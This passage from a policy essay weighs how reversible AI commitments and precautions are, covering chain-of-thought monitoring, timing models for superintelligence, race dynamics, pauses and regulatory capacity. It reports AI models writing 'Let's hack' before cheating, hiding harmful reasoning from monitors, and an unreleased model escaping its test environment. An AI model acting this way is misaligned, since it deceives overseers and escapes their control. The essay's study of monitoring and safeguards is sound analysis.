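Leaving the present approach could also make AI less safe. Current reasoning models write out chains of thought, and developers can use another AI system to read them and flag signs of planned misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity". In tests, models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" when they were about to cheat or cause damage.

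The opportunity exists partly because of how a transformer works. The model processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information can't flow from a later layer back to an earlier one. To continue a long series of steps, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and read it again, so the text serves as its working memory. People can usually understand this text because the model learned from human language.

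Monitoring can miss harmful reasoning because a model may do easy tasks without writing its reasoning down, or write harmless reasoning while the harmful part stays hidden. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as one safeguard among several, and they describe four ways developers could lose this safeguard. The last column of the table is an inference from how each change works, although they suggest returning to an earlier version of the model if its reasoning becomes less readable during training.

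| Change | Effect on the written reasoning | Likely way back |
|---|---|---|
| Much more training that rewards only results | It drifts away from ordinary language | Return to an earlier version and change the training |
| Rewards for how the reasoning looks | It looks acceptable but reflects the model's decisions less faithfully | Remove those rewards and retrain |
| Indirect pressure, such as rewards for pleasing final answers | The same habits spread to the reasoning | Find the cause, then retrain |
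| A design that reasons in internal numbers, called latent reasoning | The model may not need to write its reasoning at all | Train a new model with the older design |

OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. How hard such a decline is to reverse depends on its cause. If the training rewards caused it, a developer may be able to correct them within months. If the model's design caused it, the developer has to train another model, and by then customers may depend on abilities that the older design lacks.

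Latent reasoning is the most serious of the four because it could become a lasting competitive advantage. If a model could reach the same answer faster without writing out its steps, a developer that kept the readable design would have higher costs than its rivals. Chip makers and programmers would then improve the tools for latent reasoning, which would widen the gap, as in Arthur's model. All three conditions of the test could then hold. Developers would know of a safer alternative because they had used it before, but no single company could afford to go back.

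Lock-in to the transformer currently gives some protection against losing readable reasoning, so a government that funds alternatives should check how each would affect readability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an inexpensive check, in which an ordinary language model scores whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer. A falling score would give a developer early warning that the reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, though a good score would not prove that nothing was hidden.

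The readability of a model's reasoning also affects which safety arguments developers can make later. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers how a developer could use monitoring of its model's reasoning to argue that the model is safe enough to deploy. The developer would need evidence that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. If the reasoning became unreadable, developers might train another model to translate it into text, but they would also have to show that the translation was accurate.

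Developers can most easily protect the readability of a model's reasoning before they commit to the model's design. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to proceed with a design that can't be monitored, and explain the decision publicly if they release the model. They do not recommend promising unconditionally to preserve today's form of reasoning, because some training that acts directly on the reasoning might make models safer. A developer could instead measure readability before and after each major change, and keep the older design usable until it knows whether the new one is equally easy to monitor.

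## Checking whether the precaution can itself be undone

A promise never to change how AI models reason, a licensing law and a pause in training would all be precautions, but they would also be commitments. Some precautions are reversible within days, while others leave costs that outlast the restriction. The measures used for other commitments apply here too, and four costs could be permanent. The times are rough judgments.

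| Cost of the precaution | When it becomes permanent | Reversal time | What nobody can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die before the benefits arrive | At each death | Never | Their lives |
| A rival takes the lead | When the rival catches up or deploys a decisive system | Months to years, or never | Whatever the rival did with its lead |
| A law outlasts its reasons | When its supporters can block repeal | Years to decades | Benefits that people went without in the meantime |
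| A temporary restriction becomes a ban | When nobody is willing or able to restart | Decades, perhaps never | Everything the technology would have provided until then |

### People who die while others wait

About 170,000 people die every day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at mental work, could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. Critics compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because refusing surgery, unlike refusing to play roulette, doesn't keep the patient safe. The patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon but could die during the wait.

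Bostrom counts only people who are alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching today gives people longer lives on average than never launching, unless the chance of catastrophe is above about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be about 33 percent.

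Waiting is worthwhile if safety research reduces the danger quickly enough. Let p be the chance that a launch today ends in catastrophe, and k the rate at which research reduces it. On Bostrom's assumptions, people now alive gain by waiting as long as

kp > (1 − p)/40 − 1/1,400

The left side is the amount by which a year of research reduces the risk. The right side is the chance of dying of something else that year, and so missing a successful launch, minus a small credit for the year lived. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, k is 0.105 and waiting stops being worthwhile once p falls to 18.6 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait is eight months. With 50 percent it is 9.4 years, and with 5 percent launching immediately is best.

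Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 percent. The best pause is 1.3 years whether the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent. Bostrom argues that if the system is still years away, people now alive would often gain by reaching it sooner and pausing once it is finished.

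The argument assumes that new treatments reach everyone at once and that only superintelligence can provide them. Bostrom accepts that if ordinary medicine became able to slow aging, people could reasonably wait much longer.

### If future generations count

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but adding them to the formula makes the best wait much longer. Suppose, with an invented figure, that humanity's survival would bring 10,000 years of future people's lives for each person alive today, roughly what today's population would produce by staying the same size for 10,000 years. A delay only postpones those lives, while a catastrophe prevents all of them. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait increases from eight months to about 24 years, by which time the risk is 1.6 percent.

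This calculation assumes humanity survives the wait. If other dangers carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them, the best wait would be about 19 years. At 1 percent a year, it would be less than seven years. Someone who cares about future generations therefore has reason to favor a long delay only if the world without superintelligence is fairly safe.

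### Limiting risk without losing the lead

A country that slows its own developers may lose its lead to a rival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of human control below a ceiling and to never delay any stage of development by more than 12 months.

Gan's scenario begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the alternative, the developer stops improving its models for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then do the same development in 18 months with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent. It uses the rest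 for safety research.

The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but all of the value in the first two years, because the developer serves nobody until month 30.

The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. Without any research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes 17.2 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no strategy can keep both promises. Gan's strategy works at 69 percent or more, and the 8 percent risk applies at 69 percent. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed level, a version that gives up fewer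 services, only 4.1 percent over five years, also leaves a risk of 8 percent.

These results rest on judgments rather than measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example" and with high uncertainty. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from another of the project's guesses, that strict regulation would reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. The 8 percent result also assumes that safety knowledge gained on early models fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models advanced, the strategy would require more productive research than the scenario assumes.

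Ending the pause also wouldn't restore the lead it had used up. If the regulator learned ten months in that safety research was achieving little, it could restart development, but the rival would already be ten months closer.

### When rivalry makes waiting worthless

Gan treats the rival's distance as fixed. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines what two rivals would choose if the first to deploy won everything. Let V be the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is safe, and D the loss that each side suffers in a catastrophe. The expected results for one side are:

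Deploy first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Let the rival deploy first = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice. Each side does better by deploying first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. With invented figures of 100 for V, 10 for I, 50 percent for π and 200 for D, deploying first is worth −60 and letting the rival do so is worth −100. Both sides therefore race, although both would get zero if neither deployed. If D were 2,000, the results would be −960 and −1,000, and deploying first would still be better by 40. Tan calls the range in which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

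Waiting has no option value in Tan's model, because the rival makes the mistake anyway. The side that waits gives up the prize and gets no protection in return. A side that thinks its own system is safer has even more reason to hurry.

This conclusion assumes that the rival will deploy if the other side holds back. If a reliable agreement stopped both, waiting would be worth zero, which is better than −60. Tan accepts that monitoring could calm the race while neither side is close to deploying, but expects that a side would rush if it saw its rival about to win. Sharing the prize would make rushing less tempting. In the example, if the loser could count on more than 40 percent of the prize, each side would prefer to let the other go first. A RAND study that Tan cites found that mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins, if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage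 of being first.

Tan describes the benefits lost through delay as recoverable and finite. That may be true for humanity as a whole, but not for the people in Bostrom's argument who die before the benefits arrive.

### The option of not legislating

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies option value to AI laws. A legislature that passes nothing today can still act next year, when it knows more about which problems are real. Rinehart adds that the government can already use consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination law in the meantime. This resembles Arrow and Fisher's case for leaving the redwoods standing, except that here the irreversible step is the law. The argument is strongest when the harm could easily be repaired and the law preventing it would be difficult to repeal.

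Some laws are easy to undo, but others outlast the reasons for them. Colorado replaced its broad AI law about two years after passing it. In January 1974, during an oil shortage, Congress set a temporary national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. It made the limit permanent a year later and kept it until 1995, nine years after oil prices collapsed.

Nuclear power shows that changing a rule may not quickly restore what it held back. US regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. They created a simpler licensing process in 1989 but didn't approve a reactor under it until 2012. The first two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because the industry had lost experienced workers and suppliers. Licensing was only one cause of the gap. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than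 power companies had expected, and construction costs rose sharply, so the companies might have built few reactors under any rules.

A sunset clause is an expiry date written into a law, like the three-year limit in the House's draft on preemption. Congress gave its 1994 ban on many semiautomatic weapons a ten-year limit, and the ban ended in 2004. But when 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act came up for renewal, Congress made 14 of them permanent. A sunset clause therefore makes a law easier to end, but it doesn't guarantee that the law ends when it should, and it can also end a precaution that people still need.

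Waiting to legislate has permanent downsides of its own. Rinehart thinks that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but detection helps only if people can still respond to what they find. Legislators who wait may also have to act in a hurry and choose worse policies. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that a political backlash against disruption from AI could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.

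Rinehart's argument is persuasive against detailed, permanent rules for problems nobody yet understands, but much weaker against a duty to report incidents. Such a duty costs little, is fairly easy to repeal, and produces the information Rinehart wants legislators to wait for.

### Short pauses and long ones

Companies reversed several pauses within weeks in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its restricted test environment. By OpenAI's account, part of that pause lasted two weeks, and the company restarted its largest planned training run on August 28. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause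 over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had AI agents attack its defenses during the pause. The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before restarting. Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5, which stopped customers' use of the model but not training, ended after 19 days.

These pauses were easy to reverse because the companies kept their staff, chips and data, and had strong commercial reasons to resume. OpenAI could end its pauses without anyone else's agreement and without outside confirmation that its systems were secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research, two safety organizations, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and had not verified the repairs.

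A long pause could be hard to undo. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Semafor reports that the plan calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. Over 14 years, many researchers would change careers, and the agencies enforcing the pause would gain staff and supporters with reasons to continue it. Restarting might also require both governments to agree. The pause could instead collapse if a country cheated, or end in a sudden leap in AI capabilities because unused chips and better algorithms had accumulated.

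Bostrom expects these dangers to depend on who imposes the pause. If a leading developer slows down alone, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and a strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development can't continue anywhere else.

On Bostrom's assumptions, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can cancel its benefit. If the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, which raises average remaining life from 700 to about 910 years. A permanent ban would leave people with 40 years, so the pause is worth starting only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 24 percent. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the eight-month pause adds less than one year to average remaining life, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a permanent ban would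 cancel that gain. Someone who counts future generations could accept a much higher chance, because people living under a ban would still have descendants, who might one day repeal it.

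## Ranking the commitments and timing the precautions

These entries are rough judgments. The last column grades the evidence about timing and permanence, not about how much harm a commitment would do.

| Commitment | Closing date | Reversal time | Unrecoverable share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or loss of human control | Unknown, possibly years before the event | Never | All | Weak: arguments, expert estimates and a few incidents |
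| Release of model weights | The first download by a stranger, or a theft | Never | Nearly all the harm the file can do, though that harm may shrink | Strong on permanence, moderate on harm |
| Spread of know-how | The first public demonstration | Never, though unused skills fade over decades | Nearly all | Moderate on direction, weak on speed |
| Data centers and chips | The start of construction | Immediate to switch off, up to a decade for chips to wear out | Part of the money | Strong on costs, weak on how a halt would work |
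| Economic dependence | When too few people can still do the work, perhaps 3 to 13 years | Months to years | Low for most uses, high if vital services fail | Weak: surveys measure use, not dependence |
| The industry's political power | Passage of a lasting federal preemption law | One or two elections for campaign money, decades for a law | The harm done before rules arrive | Moderate, mostly American |
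| Reliance on one technical approach | When chips, tools and customers all depend on it | Months to more than five years | Usually low | Weak: models and disputed history |
| Precautions that are hard to undo | Passage of a law or the start of a long pause | Days to decades | Lives and benefits lost in the meantime | Moderate for laws, weak for long pauses |

No single column is enough to rank the commitments by priority, because the ranking also depends on how large the loss would be and how likely people are to want to change course.

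### A rule for keeping an option open

Suppose a government reviews its AI policy every two years. For each commitment, it can pay to keep the alternative open until the next review, or let the commitment go ahead. It should pay if

p × q × f × L > the cost of keeping the option open

Here p is the chance that people will want to reverse the commitment, and q is the chance that, if they do, the option will have closed before the review date. L is the loss if nobody undoes any of it, and f is the share of that loss that can't be recovered. All values below are invented. L and the last two columns are in billions of dollars.

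| Option | p | q | f | L | p × q × f × L | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay able to prevent a catastrophe | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Withhold a model's weights | 0.05 | 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 45 | 10 |
| Keep state regulation possible by avoiding a preemption law | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 300 | 13.5 | 2 |
| Delay a group of data centers | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 200 | 4.8 | 50 |

For the weights, q is 1 because publishing them closes the option immediately. The government should pay to keep every option open except the one on data centers, where delay would cost about ten times the value it protects.

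If the government can't afford every precaution, it should compare how much each one protects per dollar. The figure is 10 for catastrophe, 6.75 for the preemption law and 4.5 for the weights. The law ranks ahead of the weights, although less is at stake, because keeping state regulation possible costs so little.

The rule assumes that paying the cost is certain to keep the option open. If spending $100 billion gave the government only a one-in-ten chance of staying able to prevent a catastrophe, the spending would protect $100 billion on average, and the government would only break even.

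The ranking also depends heavily on p. If p for catastrophe were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 50, the expected loss would be $0.5 billion, and spending $100 billion to avoid it would make no sense. The break-even value is 1 in 500. Two advisers who put p at 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 can therefore recommend the same policy without resolving their disagreement, but an adviser who puts it at 1 in 1,000 should disagree with both.

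### When the loss has no limit

The $100 trillion loss in the example is roughly one year of world output, and many people would consider that far too low a figure for human extinction. Some scholars argue that the loss from extinction would be infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept this logic but doubt that it settles AI policy. Powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefits could be as unlimited as its risks.

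The rule stops working if L is infinite. Any p above zero then justifies any precaution, however expensive, and the rule can't rank two precautions because both prevent an infinite expected loss. A precaution that slightly raised the chance of extinction by another cause would also add an infinite expected loss, so both sides of the comparison would be infinite.

A government can avoid this by comparing how much each precaution lowers the chance of catastrophe per dollar, which requires no value for L. It can also set L to a very large finite loss and publish the break-even p, at which its decision would change. With L at $1,000 trillion, the break-even p falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. Readers who disagree about the value of the future can then see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

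### How one commitment can worsen another

The table treats each commitment separately, although some make others more likely or harder to undo. Suppose losing the chance to regulate would raise p for catastrophe by 0.01. That would add $500 billion (0.01 × 0.5 × 1 × 100,000) to the expected loss from catastrophe. The direct unrecoverable loss from the preemption law is $90 billion (0.3 × 300), so the indirect effect is more than five times as large.

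The government has a 30 percent chance of losing the option, so the indirect effect adds $150 billion to the $13.5 billion in the law's row. Protecting state regulation would then matter more than withholding the weights. The indirect effect would equal the direct one even if losing the option raised p by only about 0.0009.

For data centers, a similar adjustment could reverse the decision. If building them raised p by slightly more than 0.003, delaying them would be worth $50 billion. But building them might instead lower p, since governments can find and switch off large concentrations of chips. Ranking data centers near the top would require evidence that construction adds more danger than it removes by improving control.

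### From investment to late regulation

Investment could plausibly make serious harm more likely by delaying useful laws. It gives AI companies and their backers more money and more reason to spend it on politics, and that spending could make legislators reluctant to regulate.

The link from money to political spending is well documented. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million. Most of the money went to Republicans. These donors had business reasons to care about AI rules, though they may have had other reasons to give.

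The link between spending and legislators' reluctance is much weaker. Miller and colleagues also report that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Data center investment helped create the opposition. Texas and Ohio are centers of data center construction, and Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio campaigned on voters' unease about it. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also finds that opposition to data centers influenced key races. A former White House adviser quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* expects members of Congress to fear voters more than industry spending on this issue.

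A reluctant minority can easily delay legislation, because 41 senators can block most bills. The industry may already have that many on its side for reasons unrelated to money.

The last link, from late laws to serious harm, is the hardest to judge because it depends on when the harm arrives and whether the law would have prevented it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that heavy political spending is 90 percent likely, and that if it happens, there is a 30 percent chance that it makes enough legislators yield. If they yield, there is a 50 percent chance that this delays a useful law for years, and a 20 percent chance that such a delay removes the last opportunity to prevent a serious harm. The probability of the whole chain is then 2.7 percent. Each step can sound plausible even though the whole chain is unlikely, but 2.7 percent would still matter if the harm were permanent.

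### Who would put which commitment first

The strongest advocates of early action rank catastrophe first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would predictably kill everyone, and they call for an immediate worldwide halt. The philosopher William MacAskill disagrees with them about how likely this is, but he told a critic in the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it will be "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development". The difference in policy depends on how likely catastrophe is, and also on whether people will have time to use that option.

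Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, worries most about the theft of weights and technical secrets. According to Winter and Bullock, he predicts that the US government will take over the development of the most advanced AI, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028, and believes that companies could not now stop a determined Chinese effort to steal their models. Whether theft should rank first depends on how long secrecy preserves a lead. If rivals can reproduce a capability on their own within months, better security gains less time than he hopes, although it still prevents them from stealing the finished model.

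Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, fears that AI development will become closed and centralized, and wants to speed up technologies that favor defense over attack. He and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether defenders can keep up once many people have powerful AI. Defenders probably have a better chance in software than in biology.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the erosion of people's economic and political leverage as serious as a sudden takeover. Their critics expect voters to push back long before they lose that leverage. Evidence that citizens who lose income to AI also lose influence over policy would support Kulveit and colleagues, while evidence that governments respond by taxing AI profits and sharing the proceeds would support the critics.

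Others worry most about precautions that are hard to undo. Winter and Bullock cite Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who wants governments to enforce existing laws and support voluntary standards instead of writing new AI rules. This position assumes that AI harms will be familiar and repairable. Bostrom's argument about people who would die during a delay also gives early deployment more weight, but he and advocates of delay disagree partly about how much future generations should count, a moral question that no experiment can settle.

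### Building capacity before writing rules

The latest safe time to start a precaution is the earliest plausible closing date minus the time needed to prepare. If an agency needs three years to hire specialists and learn to test frontier models, and the closing date could come in as little as four years, the agency has one year to start. The lead times below are rough judgments.

| Precaution | Lead time | When to start |
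|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | One to several years | Before the model exists |
| Expert staff and testing capacity in government | Two to five years | Now |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | One to two years | Now |
| Rules that take effect when a specified danger appears | One to three years | Before the danger is likely |
| Fallbacks for hospitals, payments and other vital services | Months to years | Before experienced staff leave |
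| Limits on preemption | None | Before each vote on a federal bill |
| Restrictions on ordinary data centers | Months | At a review date, unless evidence of indirect harm appears |

Several of the items to start now come from Winter and Bullock, whose strategy of "radical optionality" is to avoid heavy regulation in the short term while governments build the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI might, within ten years, change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, that its capabilities and risks are very uncertain, that it will eventually need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. If so, a government that waits until the need is obvious will probably regulate hastily and badly.

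The strategy is "radical" in how much they would have governments spend on it. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing could be worthwhile, because it might still improve the outcome of the most important invention in history. In their view, governments should worry only about costs that slow innovation.

Some of the measures take very little effort. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced systems report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the plan after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

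They would also protect employees who report serious dangers even when their company has broken no law. California's 2025 law on frontier developers gives special protection to employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. A federal bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security.

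Hiring would take longer. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Because governments can't match the highest private salaries, Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of outside experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They also propose requiring companies to meet security standards to win federal contracts. In the podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that the European approach risks producing rules that nobody has the expertise to enforce.

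Capacity also includes the power to update a rule. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have needed a new law to change the threshold, while an agency with authority over the definition could have changed it much faster. An agency applying Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits would need similar authority, and staff who can tell when to raise the cap.

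Winter and Bullock argue that if Congress broadly bans state AI laws, it might never follow with substantial federal rules, since only 27 of its bills became law in 2023. They propose that Congress first decide on a federal rule, then override only the state laws that deal with the same problem.

A single bill can both build capacity and close off options. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the House draft containing the preemption would also write existing federal AI programs into law. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the preemption, partly because they expected companies to use it in court against other state measures. A sunset clause limits the loss of options, but legislators should still ask whether they could pass the useful programs without the preemption.

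### Objections to radical optionality

New capacity might lead governments to regulate too soon. Winter and Bullock reply that gathering information and hiring experts give officials little power to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports their recommendations but is less confident about this reply. He writes in *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026) that a sufficiently determined government can turn an authority into something much more forceful than its drafters imagined.

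They share part of this concern. Their list leaves out broader emergency powers, which would help in a sudden crisis but could also help a government entrench itself or punish opponents. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials used or threatened to use powers that a government might legitimately want in an emergency. Without broader powers, however, an agency could detect a dangerous system and still lack the authority to stop it. A narrow power to suspend a system for a few weeks, subject to court review, would reduce that gap with less risk of abuse.

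Flexible agencies may also be less democratic. An agency that can skip public consultation can respond faster, but citizens lose a chance to object. Winter and Bullock accept this trade-off and argue that an unprepared government would probably act even less democratically in a crisis.

Expertise can disappear as well. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) describes capacity as useful to companies and the public over the long term. One reader responded that a Supreme Court ruling on June 29, 2026 had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence by letting the president dismiss its members at will, which makes it very difficult to build an expert staff. If a new president can dismiss the experts, some of the capacity may last no longer than one administration. Spreading it across several agencies, states and allied countries would make it more durable.

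Another reader distinguished building the ability to act from the harder task of deciding when to use it. The ability is worth nothing if nobody uses it in time. In the invented example, staying able to prevent a catastrophe costs $100 billion. This protects $1,000 billion if the government is certain to act when needed, but only an expected $50 billion if the chance that it acts is 5 percent. Governments can improve the odds by writing into law, in advance, the conditions that trigger action.

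People who favor immediate strict regulation object instead that capacity may arrive too late. If an agency needs three years to build capacity and there is a 10 percent chance that the closing date comes sooner, building it does not reduce that risk. Bullock concedes that someone confident in the benefits of restrictive rules will find the strategy insufficient, but maintains that it would still improve on the status quo.

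Winter and Bullock add that stricter measures are politically unrealistic. In April 2026 they gave the example of a moratorium on data center construction, which they said had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Four months later the governor of Texas halted grid connections for new data centers. His order was temporary and not a statute, but it is a reason to distrust forecasts of what is politically possible. A government could prepare stricter measures while it builds capacity, without adopting them yet.

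Even with "almost unlimited" spending, governments still need to rank the measures. Money may be plentiful, but qualified testers, secure facilities and legislators' attention are scarce, and using them for one measure takes them away from another.

### Errors that spoil a ranking

Some mistakes can change the order even when every individual estimate looks reasonable:

- Double counting. If the 2 percent chance of catastrophe already includes disasters that follow from weak regulation, adding the law's $150 billion indirect effect to the $1,000 billion in the catastrophe row counts the same loss twice. The $150 billion belongs in the decision about the law, but not in a total for all commitments.
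- Multiplying averages that depend on each other. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, p is 4 percent and q is 90 percent. With slow progress, p is zero and q is 10 percent. The averages are 2 and 50 percent, which give an expected loss of $1,000 billion, but the correct figure is $1,800 billion because the danger and the shortage of time come together.
- Using different review dates. A 30 percent chance that an option closes within ten years does not belong beside a 30 percent chance that another closes within two.
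- Judging a whole category instead of the next decision. Stopping all data centers would be a drastic step, but a government usually decides about one permit or one group of projects. Similarly, a developer can often choose another stage of testing instead of choosing between publication and permanent secrecy.
- Counting sunk costs as a reason to continue, or a company's losses as if they were society's. When a bankrupt owner sells a data center cheaply, most of the owner's loss becomes the buyer's gain.
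- Treating the precaution as temporary when it may last. A pause with a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent costs more than the months on its schedule.
- Giving only one figure for each factor. If p, q, f and L were each three times too high, their product would be 81 times too high, and the $1,000 billion for catastrophe would shrink to about $12 billion, well below the cost of the precaution.
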